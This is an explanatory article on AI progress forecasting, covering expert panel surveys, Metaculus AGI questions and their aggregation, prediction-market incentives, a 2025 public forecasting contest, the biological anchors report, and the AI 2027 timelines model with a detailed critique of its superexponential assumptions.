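Another objection was that even the slowest scenario panelists could choose assumed too much progress. In this "slow" scenario, by the end of 2030, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It can also make a three-minute song that listeners rate as highly as a major label's, and robots in some homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher. One critic put the chance of AI reaching even this level by 2030 at well under one in a thousand, and thought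 that calling it "slow" would push people toward expecting more.

An author replied that panelists had to pick the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. Some panelists had instead complained that the slow scenario had already happened. The team had tried describing current abilities first, but left that description out to keep the survey short.

The reply explains how a skeptic could answer, but the answers remain hard to interpret because someone who expects AI to stall completely and someone who expects dishwasher-loading robots would both choose "slow". The original report described the 28% for this scenario as the chance that progress would "plateau at close-to-current levels", which fits the first view much better than the second. The critic's own estimate looks far too low for the software part, since by May 2026 a model could complete three-hour software tasks 80% of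 the time. That result doesn't show that the estimate was too low for household robots.

The wording still matters because later waves use the scenarios as conditions for other forecasts. In Wave 10, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected US life expectancy in 2100 to be 85 years after slow progress and 95 after rapid progress. If "slow" includes a good deal of progress, the ten-year gap understates the difference between rapid progress and none.

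### AGI by 2050, if it arrives

Wave 8 ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and included a direct question about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Panelists gave the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year they expected this to happen, assuming it does. This question also depends on the panel's opinion, but panelists forecast the probability of a majority instead of the size of a vote, which avoids the 2025 confusion.

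AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of human labor. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's post gives another definition, a commercial system that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This second definition requires greater skill but sets no cost limit, so the two could be met years apart. The post links the published dates to the first definition.

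The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it does arrive, the median forecast year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. The post's heading describes the experts' forecast as a "median forecast that it will occur by 2050", which leaves out the condition that AGI arrives.

Multiplying by 0.8 removes the condition and gives an overall chance of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8). That is halfway between the conditional chances for 2050 (50%) and 2065 (75%), so linear interpolation gives a date in mid-2057. The exact year depends on the shape of the curve between those years, but the overall 50% date falls in the late 2050s, several years after the date in the heading.

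This calculation is only approximate, because the 80% and the 2050 are medians taken separately across many people. Imagine a panel of three:

| Panelist | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance by 2050 if it arrives | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| B | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| C | 95% | 80% | 76% |

The medians of the first two columns are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, but the median of the panelists' overall chances is 30%. The institute could remove the uncertainty by multiplying each panelist's own answers and then taking the median.

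### Forecasts and events up to December 2026

Wave 4 included a question about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed on December 20, 2025, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%, about five years earlier than the median forecast.

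The forecasts did miss, but a reader pointed out how few problems were involved. The set contained 15, so 33% means five correct answers, and each problem is worth almost seven percentage points. The four best earlier models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 therefore added only two problems to those AI systems had already solved. The question counts the best score on any version of the test, so a later, harder set of problems cannot lower the result.

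In Wave 8, panelists forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which is the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. For the end of 2026, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That already exceeded the public's forecast and was close to the other two, with more than seven months left in the year. METR had found that the time horizon for tasks completed half the time doubled every seven months over the long run. If the 80% horizon grew at the same pace, it would reach about 6.7 hours by the end of the year and 8 hours in early 2027. The median expert had given a 50% chance of reaching 8 hours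 by 2030, and the median superforecaster had given the same chance by 2028.

The panel's hardest test was its forecast, made in August and September 2025, of whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. In November 2026, mathematicians had an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems.

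If the proof counts, the Brier scores for those three forecasts are 0.81, 0.64 and 0.16. The last score is fairly good, but the event happened 14 years before its deadline. Experts had disagreed widely about 2040. A quarter gave 81% or more, another quarter gave 30% or less, and the lowest tenth gave 10% or less.

Whether the proof counts depends on the resolution criteria. LEAP requires a contribution that was probably not possible without AI, which some panelists took as a high bar and others overlooked. Many of those with low forecasts also cited the prize's rule that no one can receive the money until at least two years after a solution is published. By that reasoning, a positive resolution for 2027 was almost impossible however good AI became. If the institute does wait for the prize to be awarded, the 10% forecast for 2027 will score an excellent 0.01 despite the proof.

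In their written reasons, panelists with low forecasts argued that such problems need deep new concepts, which current AI could not supply, and that people had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. One expert quoted the president of the institute that awards the prizes, who had said in June 2025, 17 months before the proof, that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about them. Panelists with high forecasts had often relied on a remark by the head of Google DeepMind about a different problem, the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. They were right to expect a breakthrough soon, but some expected it on that problem.

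All three results suggest that the panel underestimated AI's abilities, as both groups in the 2022 tournament had. But a forecast for 2030 or 2040 can be settled early only if AI progresses faster than expected. Forecasts that were too high can't be shown to be wrong until their deadlines pass, so the early results exaggerate how much the panel underestimated AI. The LiveCodeBench forecast for 2026 is less affected by this problem because its deadline was only about a year away.

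In Wave 9, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this because the question covered only initial releases, and both models had already been released.

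### The dispute over Wave 5

In Wave 5, published in February 2026, respondents predicted when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of how accurately AI systems predict real events. The test compares AI forecasts with those superforecasters made in 2024. The median superforecaster expected AI to do so by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. In its blog post, the institute called superforecasters "the most bullish group" on AI forecasting.

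Good Judgment criticized that summary in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), arguing that many superforecasters had predicted an early win because they thought the test favored AI. Many questions concern weather, sports or financial data, where quick access to statistics helps more than judgment. The institute also tests many AI systems every two weeks, so one may succeed by luck. If 20 systems each had an independent 5% chance of a lucky win, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The full report explained these doubts, but the blog post left them out.

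Good Judgment, which supplied the panel's superforecasters, sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and companies, so it has a commercial reason to play down AI's progress at forecasting. Its complaint is partly fair, since "bullish" is misleading for people who expect a milestone but think it means little. But the passage that Good Judgment quotes from the blog post includes a shortened form of the institute's caveat, saying that the significance of the achievement "is debated".

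In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of them, from Cassi AI, had also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms, which depend less on looking up data. The panel had forecast that AI would beat superforecasters, not just match them, but this result came well before even the superforecasters' date of 2028.

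Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objected that the AI systems of 2026 were being compared with people's forecasts from 2024. Those people had worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams. The company also asked whether the leading systems were just copying market prices. GPT-4.5 seemed to have done this in an earlier test, where its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. The Forecasting Research Institute accepted that the comparison with 2024 grows less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

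A contest on Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts because people and AI systems compete at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported on December 1 that ten professional forecasters finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within the range of chance. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

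## Metaculus, prediction markets and open forecasting contests

Metaculus lets anyone take part, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute chose whom to invite onto its panel. By October 2025, about 1,800 people had given Metaculus a date for the first general AI system. Their combined median has moved by about 40 years since 2020.

### What counts as general AI

Metaculus opened two questions about AGI in 2020, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) in January and a harder one about "general" AI in August. To meet either definition, one system has to pass all four of that question's tests:

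| Test | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest | Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | Score at least 90% on average, and 75% in every subject, on the MMLU exam questions |
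| Mathematics or programming | Match the 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics section, from images of the pages (the original wording allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data) | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, at the first attempt |
| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, using suitable robot hardware |

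The system must also be "unified", which rules out a bundle of separate specialist programs. It should be able to explain its exam answers, for example, or report its progress on the car.

The question about general AI can resolve through a direct demonstration, a confident and credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts the author picks. The answer is the date when someone first publicly described the system and its abilities. Accepting developers' statements gives some influence to companies that would profit from announcing AGI.

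80,000 Hours considers this definition too strict in some ways and too loose in others. It requires robotics, which lags behind other kinds of AI, so a system could do most office jobs and still fail the model car test. But none of the tests covers long projects or original scientific ideas, so a system could pass all four without being able to do most remote work.

### Combining the forecasts

Each forecaster draws a probability curve over the possible dates. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, blends the curves into one and reports the median. With the forecasters in order from the oldest forecast (n = 1) to the newest, each one's weight is proportional to

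e^√n

This favors newcomers and people who revise their forecasts. Among 1,800 forecasters, the newest 57 have about half the total weight.

Suppose 1,743 people each gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2030 and then stopped visiting the site. If 57 enthusiasts join and each say 80%, the combined forecast rises to about 60% because it gives newer forecasts more weight, although nobody has changed their mind. A simple average would have risen only to 41%. This weighting is sensible if the newest forecasts reflect news that the older ones missed, but it gives a lot of influence to whoever happens to forecast most recently.

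Metaculus also calculates a second forecast, which gives more weight to users with good track records and makes the result more extreme, as *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* explains. For AGI forecasts, those track records have to come from other questions.

### From 2070 to 2030

These are the medians for the general AI question at different times:

| Date of forecast | Median | Years away |
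|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2070 | 50 |
| December 2024 | 2031 | 6 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | 5 |
| October 2025 | October 2033 | 8 |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | 6½ |
| Second half of 2026 | November 2030 | 4 |

The first two figures come from 80,000 Hours, and the March 2026 figure comes from a copy of the page saved by Longterm Wiki. Nearly all of the fall happened before 2025. Since then the median has moved back and forth by about three years, sometimes quickly. It came forward by four months in the second half of October 2025.

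If nothing else changes, the median also moves later as time passes without general AI. In February 2025 the combined curve gave a 25% chance of general AI by October 2026, 50% by April 2030 and 75% by April 2038. Someone who held those beliefs and saw October 2026 pass without general AI would have to spread that 25% proportionally over later dates. Their new median would be the date when the old curve reached 62.5%, around 2034. The actual median in late 2026 was November 2030, so the forecasts had become considerably more aggressive than the seven-month change since February 2025 suggests.

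*A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* helps check whether such shifts come only from new participants, because it follows named people who had published at least two forecasts. Most of those who revised their dates during 2025 moved them later, and everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. Metaculus forecasts moved in the same directions, so the recent swings probably reflect people changing their minds. The chart is rough because its author had to treat different definitions of AGI as equivalent and guess at some people's uncertainty.

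### Criteria, labels and ranges

In October 2025, the median Metaculus forecast was August 2027 for weakly general AI and October 2033 for general AI. The two questions had similar numbers of forecasters on the same site, so most of the six-year gap presumably comes from their different criteria. If Metaculus dropped the requirement that a robot assemble a model car from the harder question, a forecaster who expected robotics to be the last obstacle would give an earlier date without becoming more optimistic about AI.

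Small clarifications can have the same effect. The Loebner Prize rules were unclear about how hard the judges should try, so Metaculus's administrators said they would expect a rigorous test, since past judges had asked Winograd questions. Forecasters who had assumed a casual chat then had a reason to move their date later.

A question's title can also change. The weaker question's web address still contains its old title, which referred to the first "artificial general intelligence system". A reader who saw that title would have read the same forecast as a much bigger claim.

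The range of allowed dates can also affect the median. The general AI question's range ran to 2199 in October 2025 but ended around 2080 by March 2026. Metaculus lets people put probability beyond the last date only if the range is open. If 10% of the probability lay after 2080 and the site closed the range there, the remaining 90% would be rescaled to 100%, and the median would move to the date where the old curve reached 45%. On a curve like the one from late 2026, that date is roughly six months earlier. With an open range, the median would not change.

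### Paying for forecasts about 2046

According to Metaculus, its users earn points when a question resolves, and a forecast that does better than chance scores above zero. The site also awards cash in some tournaments. Points and cash give people little incentive to forecast AGI carefully when the question may take decades to resolve, so those who forecast it mostly do so out of interest. 80,000 Hours suspects that the question attracts people who are unusually keen on AI.

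Prediction markets offer money, but distance weakens that incentive too. Traders on a typical market buy shares that pay $1 if an event happens, and readers often treat a price of 38 cents as a 38% probability. But at 5% interest, a dollar in 20 years is worth

1 / 1.05²⁰ ≈ $0.38

today. A share that is certain to pay $1 in 2046 is therefore worth only 38 cents in 2026. If the probability is p, the interest rate is r and the payment comes after t years, the share is worth p / (1 + r)ᵗ. A 60% chance would make it worth about 23 cents.

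Interest also discourages traders from correcting mistakes. Suppose a market's price implies a 10% probability of an event by 2046, and a well-informed trader knows the true figure is 3%. She can buy "no" shares for 90 cents and expect 97 cents back in 20 years, a return of about 0.4% a year. The same 90 cents would grow to $2.39 in a savings account at 5%, so she doesn't trade and the price stays wrong. Operators can solve much of this problem by paying interest on traders' tied-up money.

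Bets on AGI are also harder to read as probabilities because AGI might change what money is worth. Someone who expects AGI to kill everyone, or to make everyone rich, has little use for a payout and will pay less for a bet that AGI arrives than their probability implies. A programmer who fears losing their job to AGI might pay more, as insurance.

Play-money sites avoid the interest problem but often have few traders. Manifold, the best known of them, has a copy of Metaculus's general AI question. Only 23 people had bet on the copy when its expected date was 2036. That date is a mean, which a long tail of late dates pulls upward, so it isn't comparable to the median on Metaculus.

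A prediction market's price can reflect traders' guesses about how someone will apply the rules, as well as their opinions about AI. Manifold's market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened when Metaculus's median for weakly general AI was October 18, 2025. One trader bet against it because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the "unified" rule. Another refused to bet because the market would resolve according to what "industry experts" agreed, and the trader considered them biased.

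Some participants have reasons to want a particular forecast. Anthony Aguirre, one of Metaculus's two founders, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter. The combined forecast depends on many people, and his role in both organizations isn't evidence of tampering. But AI company employees, investors and campaigners can all forecast, and moving the price costs little in a market with few trades. Other traders would normally profit by moving it back, but on a 20-year question the profit is too small to be worth the effort.

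### The case for platforms

Metaculus's clearest advantage over surveys is speed. The AI Impacts survey took two years to appear in a journal, while Metaculus's median can change the same day a new model is released. The site also publishes the history of each forecast, so anyone can see that its users once expected AGI around 2070. Forecasters can explain their reasoning in the comments, and the general AI question had more than 600 comments by October 2025.

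Platforms also have a scored record on short-term questions, which most people who make public statements about AGI lack. In an early comparison of questions that appeared on both sites, Metaculus's combined forecast was more accurate on average than Manifold's, so asking people for probabilities can apparently work at least as well as having them bet play money.

A good record on elections or oil prices may be a poor guide to how well someone forecasts AI, though. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls the field "a forecasting anomaly" in which the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Forecasts about AI over a year or so are therefore a more relevant test.

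### The 2025 contest

The AI Futures Project and AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, invited anyone to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). The survey was open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, and 421 people took part.

The organizers advertised on X, in a newsletter and through their own networks, and the entrants were far from typical. Epoch AI reports that 73% had some academic or professional experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that its effects would be extremely bad. (HLMI here covered only cognitive tasks, so the 2030 median isn't directly comparable to the AI Impacts survey's 2047.)

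These were the main numerical results:

| Question | Figure at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
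| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were about right as a group: two were nearly exact, one was too high and two were too low. The entrants did much better than the superforecasters had done on AI benchmarks in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, though the entrants had to forecast only one year ahead.

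The forecast that looks best, a combined figure of 40% on FrontierMath, was partly due to luck. On December 20, 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30 percentage points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it, so the errors partly canceled out when the forecasts were combined. With a different closing date, many of the same people would have produced a different median.

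Outdated starting figures explain part of the other misses. Entrants saw a record of 35% on Cybench, but the US government's AI safety institute had already measured 45%. The revenue baseline used OpenAI's figure from August 2024, but the three companies' true total at the end of the year was nearer $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied about 3.4-fold growth. That growth would have given about $22 billion from the correct baseline, so the old figure accounts for about 40% of the revenue miss. The rest came from revenue growing almost fivefold in a year, which few people expected.

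Entrants overestimated the rise in public concern, however, predicting that it would more than quadruple. Epoch AI suspects that they expected other people to take too much interest in their field. Many may also have just picked a round number.

Entrants also answered four questions about whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' dangers. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity and 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and both ratings rose. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, the median was 30%. In May 2025 the organizers expected to leave that question unresolved because OpenAI had changed its rating system, but they later counted it as a yes. The fourth question, about persuasion, has no answer because OpenAI stopped rating it.

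Some entrants also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Across the seven numerical questions, the share of ranges that contained the result varied from 58% (revenue) to 87% (SWE-bench Verified). The average was 77%, close to the 80% expected with good calibration, but only about a third of the people answering each question gave a usable range.

Few people answered the same questions on Metaculus. In early 2025, its *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* had between 8 and 15 forecasters on each of the four questions at the top of the page. Their FrontierMath forecast was 65.7%, about 25 points too high, and their revenue forecast of $16.3 billion was almost as low as the contest's.

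### Short and long timelines

People who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, but their forecasts were no more accurate. Their average accuracy score on the benchmark questions was −0.014, compared with 0.059 for the others (higher is better). This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39), since individual accuracy scores ranged from about −6 to 2.

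In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the contest's organizers note that the entrants were about right on benchmarks and had a median HLMI date of 2030, which "would naively indicate" that AI is roughly on track for 2030. But entrants with later dates forecast the benchmarks just as well, so the same reasoning would support their dates too. One year of benchmark scores can't show which forecasters are right when they disagree about what the scores mean for HLMI.

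The contest also mostly compared people with short timelines to people with medium ones. Since 90% of entrants expected HLMI by 2040, we can learn very little from it about how someone who expects HLMI in 2080 would have done.

Three AI Futures Project staff members who let the organizers publish their names came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 on the leaderboard. They did well on questions about Cybench and public concern, and lost the most points by expecting faster progress on software and research tasks. Lifland chose the scoring method and decided how questions resolved, so he kept his own entry anonymous.

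### The 2026 round

The organizers opened a second round with questions on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up research. The round closed to new forecasts on January 25, 2026. Its questions concern the end of that year, so there were no final results by early December.

One new question asks how fast METR's time horizon is doubling. The organizers take the models that set records over a 12-month period, fit a straight line to the logarithm of their time horizons, and calculate the doubling time from its slope. Fitting a line to all these models makes the answer less dependent on one lucky or faulty measurement.

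A matching market, Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, had 63 traders at one point in 2026. They put a 53% chance on a doubling time under four months and 5% on one longer than seven. One trader expected the record to rise from 4 hours 49 minutes to 19 hours during the year. That is about 3.9 times as long, or almost two doublings, so the doubling time would be about six months. The trader at first mistook the number of doublings for the number of months and concluded that the doubling time was under three months. Another trader placed a single order of 12,000 in play money, more than a quarter of the roughly 41,000 traded in total.

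Partial figures for 2026 suggest that AI again progressed faster than most forecasters expected. Todd reports that AI reached 94% on FrontierMath by September. OpenAI and Anthropic had annualized revenue of $100 billion by July, while superforecasters had expected $90 billion at the end of the year.

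## Published models and scenarios: from biological anchors to AI 2027

Forecasters on Metaculus can enter a date without explaining it, whereas a published model shows how its author reached one, though many of the inputs are guesses. The two best-known examples are a 2020 report that compared AI training to the human brain and the model behind the *AI 2027* scenario.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone could first afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The method had three steps:

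1. Estimate how much computation the training would take. Cotra used several biological reference points, or "anchors". The lowest started from the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up, and the highest from the computation in the whole of evolution.
2. Project how much computation a developer could afford in each future year, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the amount needed.
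3. Read off the year in which the affordable amount reaches the required amount.

Suppose training needs G times more computation than anyone can afford today. If spending doubles every a years, computation per dollar doubles every b years, and better algorithms halve the requirement every c years, the gap closes after

t = log₂G / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

years. To take invented numbers, a millionfold gap is about 20 doublings. If a is 5 and b and c are both 2.5, the gap closes at one doubling a year and takes 20 years. If b and c are 5 as well, it takes 33 years.

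The anchors differ by many orders of magnitude, so Cotra spread her probability across them and got a cumulative distribution over years, with a median of 2050. The result depended heavily on inputs that nobody could measure. For the lowest anchor, she assumed that better algorithms would halve the required computation every 3.5 years, up to a total reduction of about a hundredfold. The computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, had halved about every 16 months. One reader later recalled putting their own estimates into Cotra's spreadsheet and getting a median of about 2030.

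Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved the median to 2040. She also gave a 15% chance by 2030, a probability she had previously attached to 2036. She had three main reasons:

- She set a lower bar for transformative AI.
- She thought it more likely that developers could train such a system on short tasks. In her model, the cost of training is proportional to how long the AI must work before it learns whether it did well. Feedback after a day costs 86,400 times as much as feedback after a second.
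- AI had progressed surprisingly fast.

Cotra called the new numbers rough and volatile. She gave a 35% chance by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050, which oddly implies that the yearly chance falls from almost four percentage points in the late 2030s to one point in the 2040s. She later moved her 50% date earlier again, to 2031 or 2032, though for a weaker milestone. Her 2020 model had given about a 10% chance by then.

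A model can be right about what drives AI progress and still give a poor date. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026, credits the biological anchors report with predicting the AI boom and being right that AI would improve as developers used more computation, but says that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible".

### The model behind AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which AI automates coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. It has two endings, and in one of them AI kills everyone. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, turned the team's material into prose.

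Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, was already known for this kind of forecast. In 2021 he wrote the scenario "What 2026 Looks Like", which Astral Codex Ten described as a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the following years. OpenAI hired him in 2022, and he left in 2024.

Eli Lifland explained on AXRP that the story's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved later, and Lifland's own median for AGI was 2031.

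Five research supplements accompanied the story. One contained a computer model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning AI that does an AI researcher's coding work far faster and more cheaply than a person. Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic supplied most of the inputs. The simpler of its two methods extended METR's 80% time horizon. These were the central values:

| Input | Value | Where it came from |
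|---|---|---|
| Time horizon at the start | 15 minutes | METR's measurement |
| Time until it first doubles | 4.5 months | Judgment, informed by METR's 7 months for 2019–2025 and 3.5 months for 2024–2025 |
| Shortening of each later doubling, if growth is "superexponential" | 10% | Guess |
| Chance that growth is superexponential | 40–45% | Guess |
| Time horizon of a superhuman coder | 10 years (Lifland) or 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | Guess |
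| Speedup of research from AI at the start | About 1.1 times | Guess |

The program drew values for most inputs from a range around these figures, calculated a date, and repeated the process many times to get a distribution. It also assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research, starting with slightly more than one day's worth of progress on the first simulated day.

The authors preferred the second method, "benchmarks and gaps". It started from the date when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench's machine-learning tasks, then added the time needed to overcome further obstacles, such as working on much larger programs. The central guesses for this added time totaled about two years.

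The two methods gave medians of 2027 and 2028. Lifland chose 2030 as his own median for a superhuman coder, partly because he thought the model might leave something out. The supplement also included a forecast by the group FutureSearch, whose median with the same model was 2032.

### A physicist reads the code

The most detailed criticism came two months later from a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal. In titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025), the main target is the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, then n doublings take

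T × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α

months. As n grows, the total approaches T/α and never exceeds it. With T = 4.5 and α = 0.1 the limit is 45 months, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon in less than four years, whatever the starting point.

This means that some of the model's other inputs have little effect on its forecasts. Assuming 2,000 working hours in a year, Jurkovic's threshold of 1.5 months is about 10 doublings from 15 minutes, and Lifland's threshold of 10 years is about 16. If every doubling took 4.5 months, AI would reach Lifland's threshold 28 months after Jurkovic's. With doubling times that shrink, the gap is only about eight months. A Reddit user tested the full program by starting it at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely arrival date was still 2026, and the median was 2035.

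The authors defended this curve partly by arguing that, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks takes less extra skill than going from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubted that this held for AI, which has far fewer examples of long projects to learn from. He also ran the assumed research speedup backward in time and found it implied that AI progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%.

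In the second method, the supplement fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the program instead used dates that the forecasters had entered themselves. The curve gave an 80% range from early 2026 to early 2027, while Lifland's own range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. Lifland said the fit had informed his estimate.

Another problem was a graph that the team had shared widely. Its smooth curve passed close to METR's data, and Alexander had called it AI 2027's prediction, but the model had not produced it. The caption gave a 15% shortening per doubling instead of 10%, and the graph left out the two earliest AI systems.

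titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend as fitting METR's data, if allowed to explain away some of the points. He endorsed none of them. The table shows when each curve reaches the two thresholds for a superhuman coder:

| Assumption | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling is 20% shorter | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve, with research speedups | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
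| The faster growth of 2024–2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth slowly accelerates | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off | Never | Never |

The critique shows that the data available in 2025 could not determine a date, not that 2027 was wrong. By spring 2026, METR had measured a time horizon of 3.1 hours, up from 15 minutes about 14 months earlier, or 3.6 doublings. At METR's long-run trend, that growth would have taken 25 months. On the superexponential curve without research speedups, it would have taken 14, but a constant doubling time of just under four months fits equally well. The two curves will differ clearly only after more doublings.

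### What the authors conceded

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes, apologized for the graph and dropped one of their arguments for superexponential growth. They also agreed to clarify that the RE-Bench dates were adjusted by judgment and that even the "exponential" version accelerates once AI helps with research.

The AI 2027 team did not accept that their timelines model was too weak to publish. Many important factors have no good data, so a model must either guess them or leave them out, and Lifland thought guessing was better. He called the model the "least bad" one available. He said that even without assuming any superexponential growth, it gave more than a 10% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027.

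Other readers were also divided. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match to past data. *The practical value of flawed models* says its author had experimented with the code before the critique appeared and had set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero because it looked suspicious. One commenter suggested reading the model as a check that the forecasters' views did not contradict known trends, rather than as the source of those views. That is a reasonable use for a model, but it gives outsiders much less reason to trust a particular date.

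Lifland had released a revised version shortly before the critique. It gave medians of 2029 and 2030, with a 25–40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. He first commented that the critique would not move his overall median much, then edited the comment to say that it might. In July 2025, after further corrections to the model, he moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033.

### The AI Futures Model

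In December 2025 the team replaced the old program with the AI Futures Model. Its first milestone was the Automated Coder, AI that a company would give up its human programmers to keep. The dates then changed as follows:

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
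| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The later dates given at the start of 2026 came partly from a lower estimate of how much AI was already helping researchers. When titotal removed this help from Lifland's version of the original model, the median moved four years later.

The new model was also sensitive to its inputs. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in it. One, which controls whether time horizons grow superexponentially, could by itself move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters and predicts 99% automation of AI R&D in around 2032. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent groups test such influential models as thoroughly as climate and economic models are tested.

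In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier, mainly because AI coding had improved faster than expected. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the time horizon he required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because the coding model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone moves the forecast about six months earlier. The team also gave some weight to the commercial success of Anthropic's Claude Code, which had reached annualized revenue of $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

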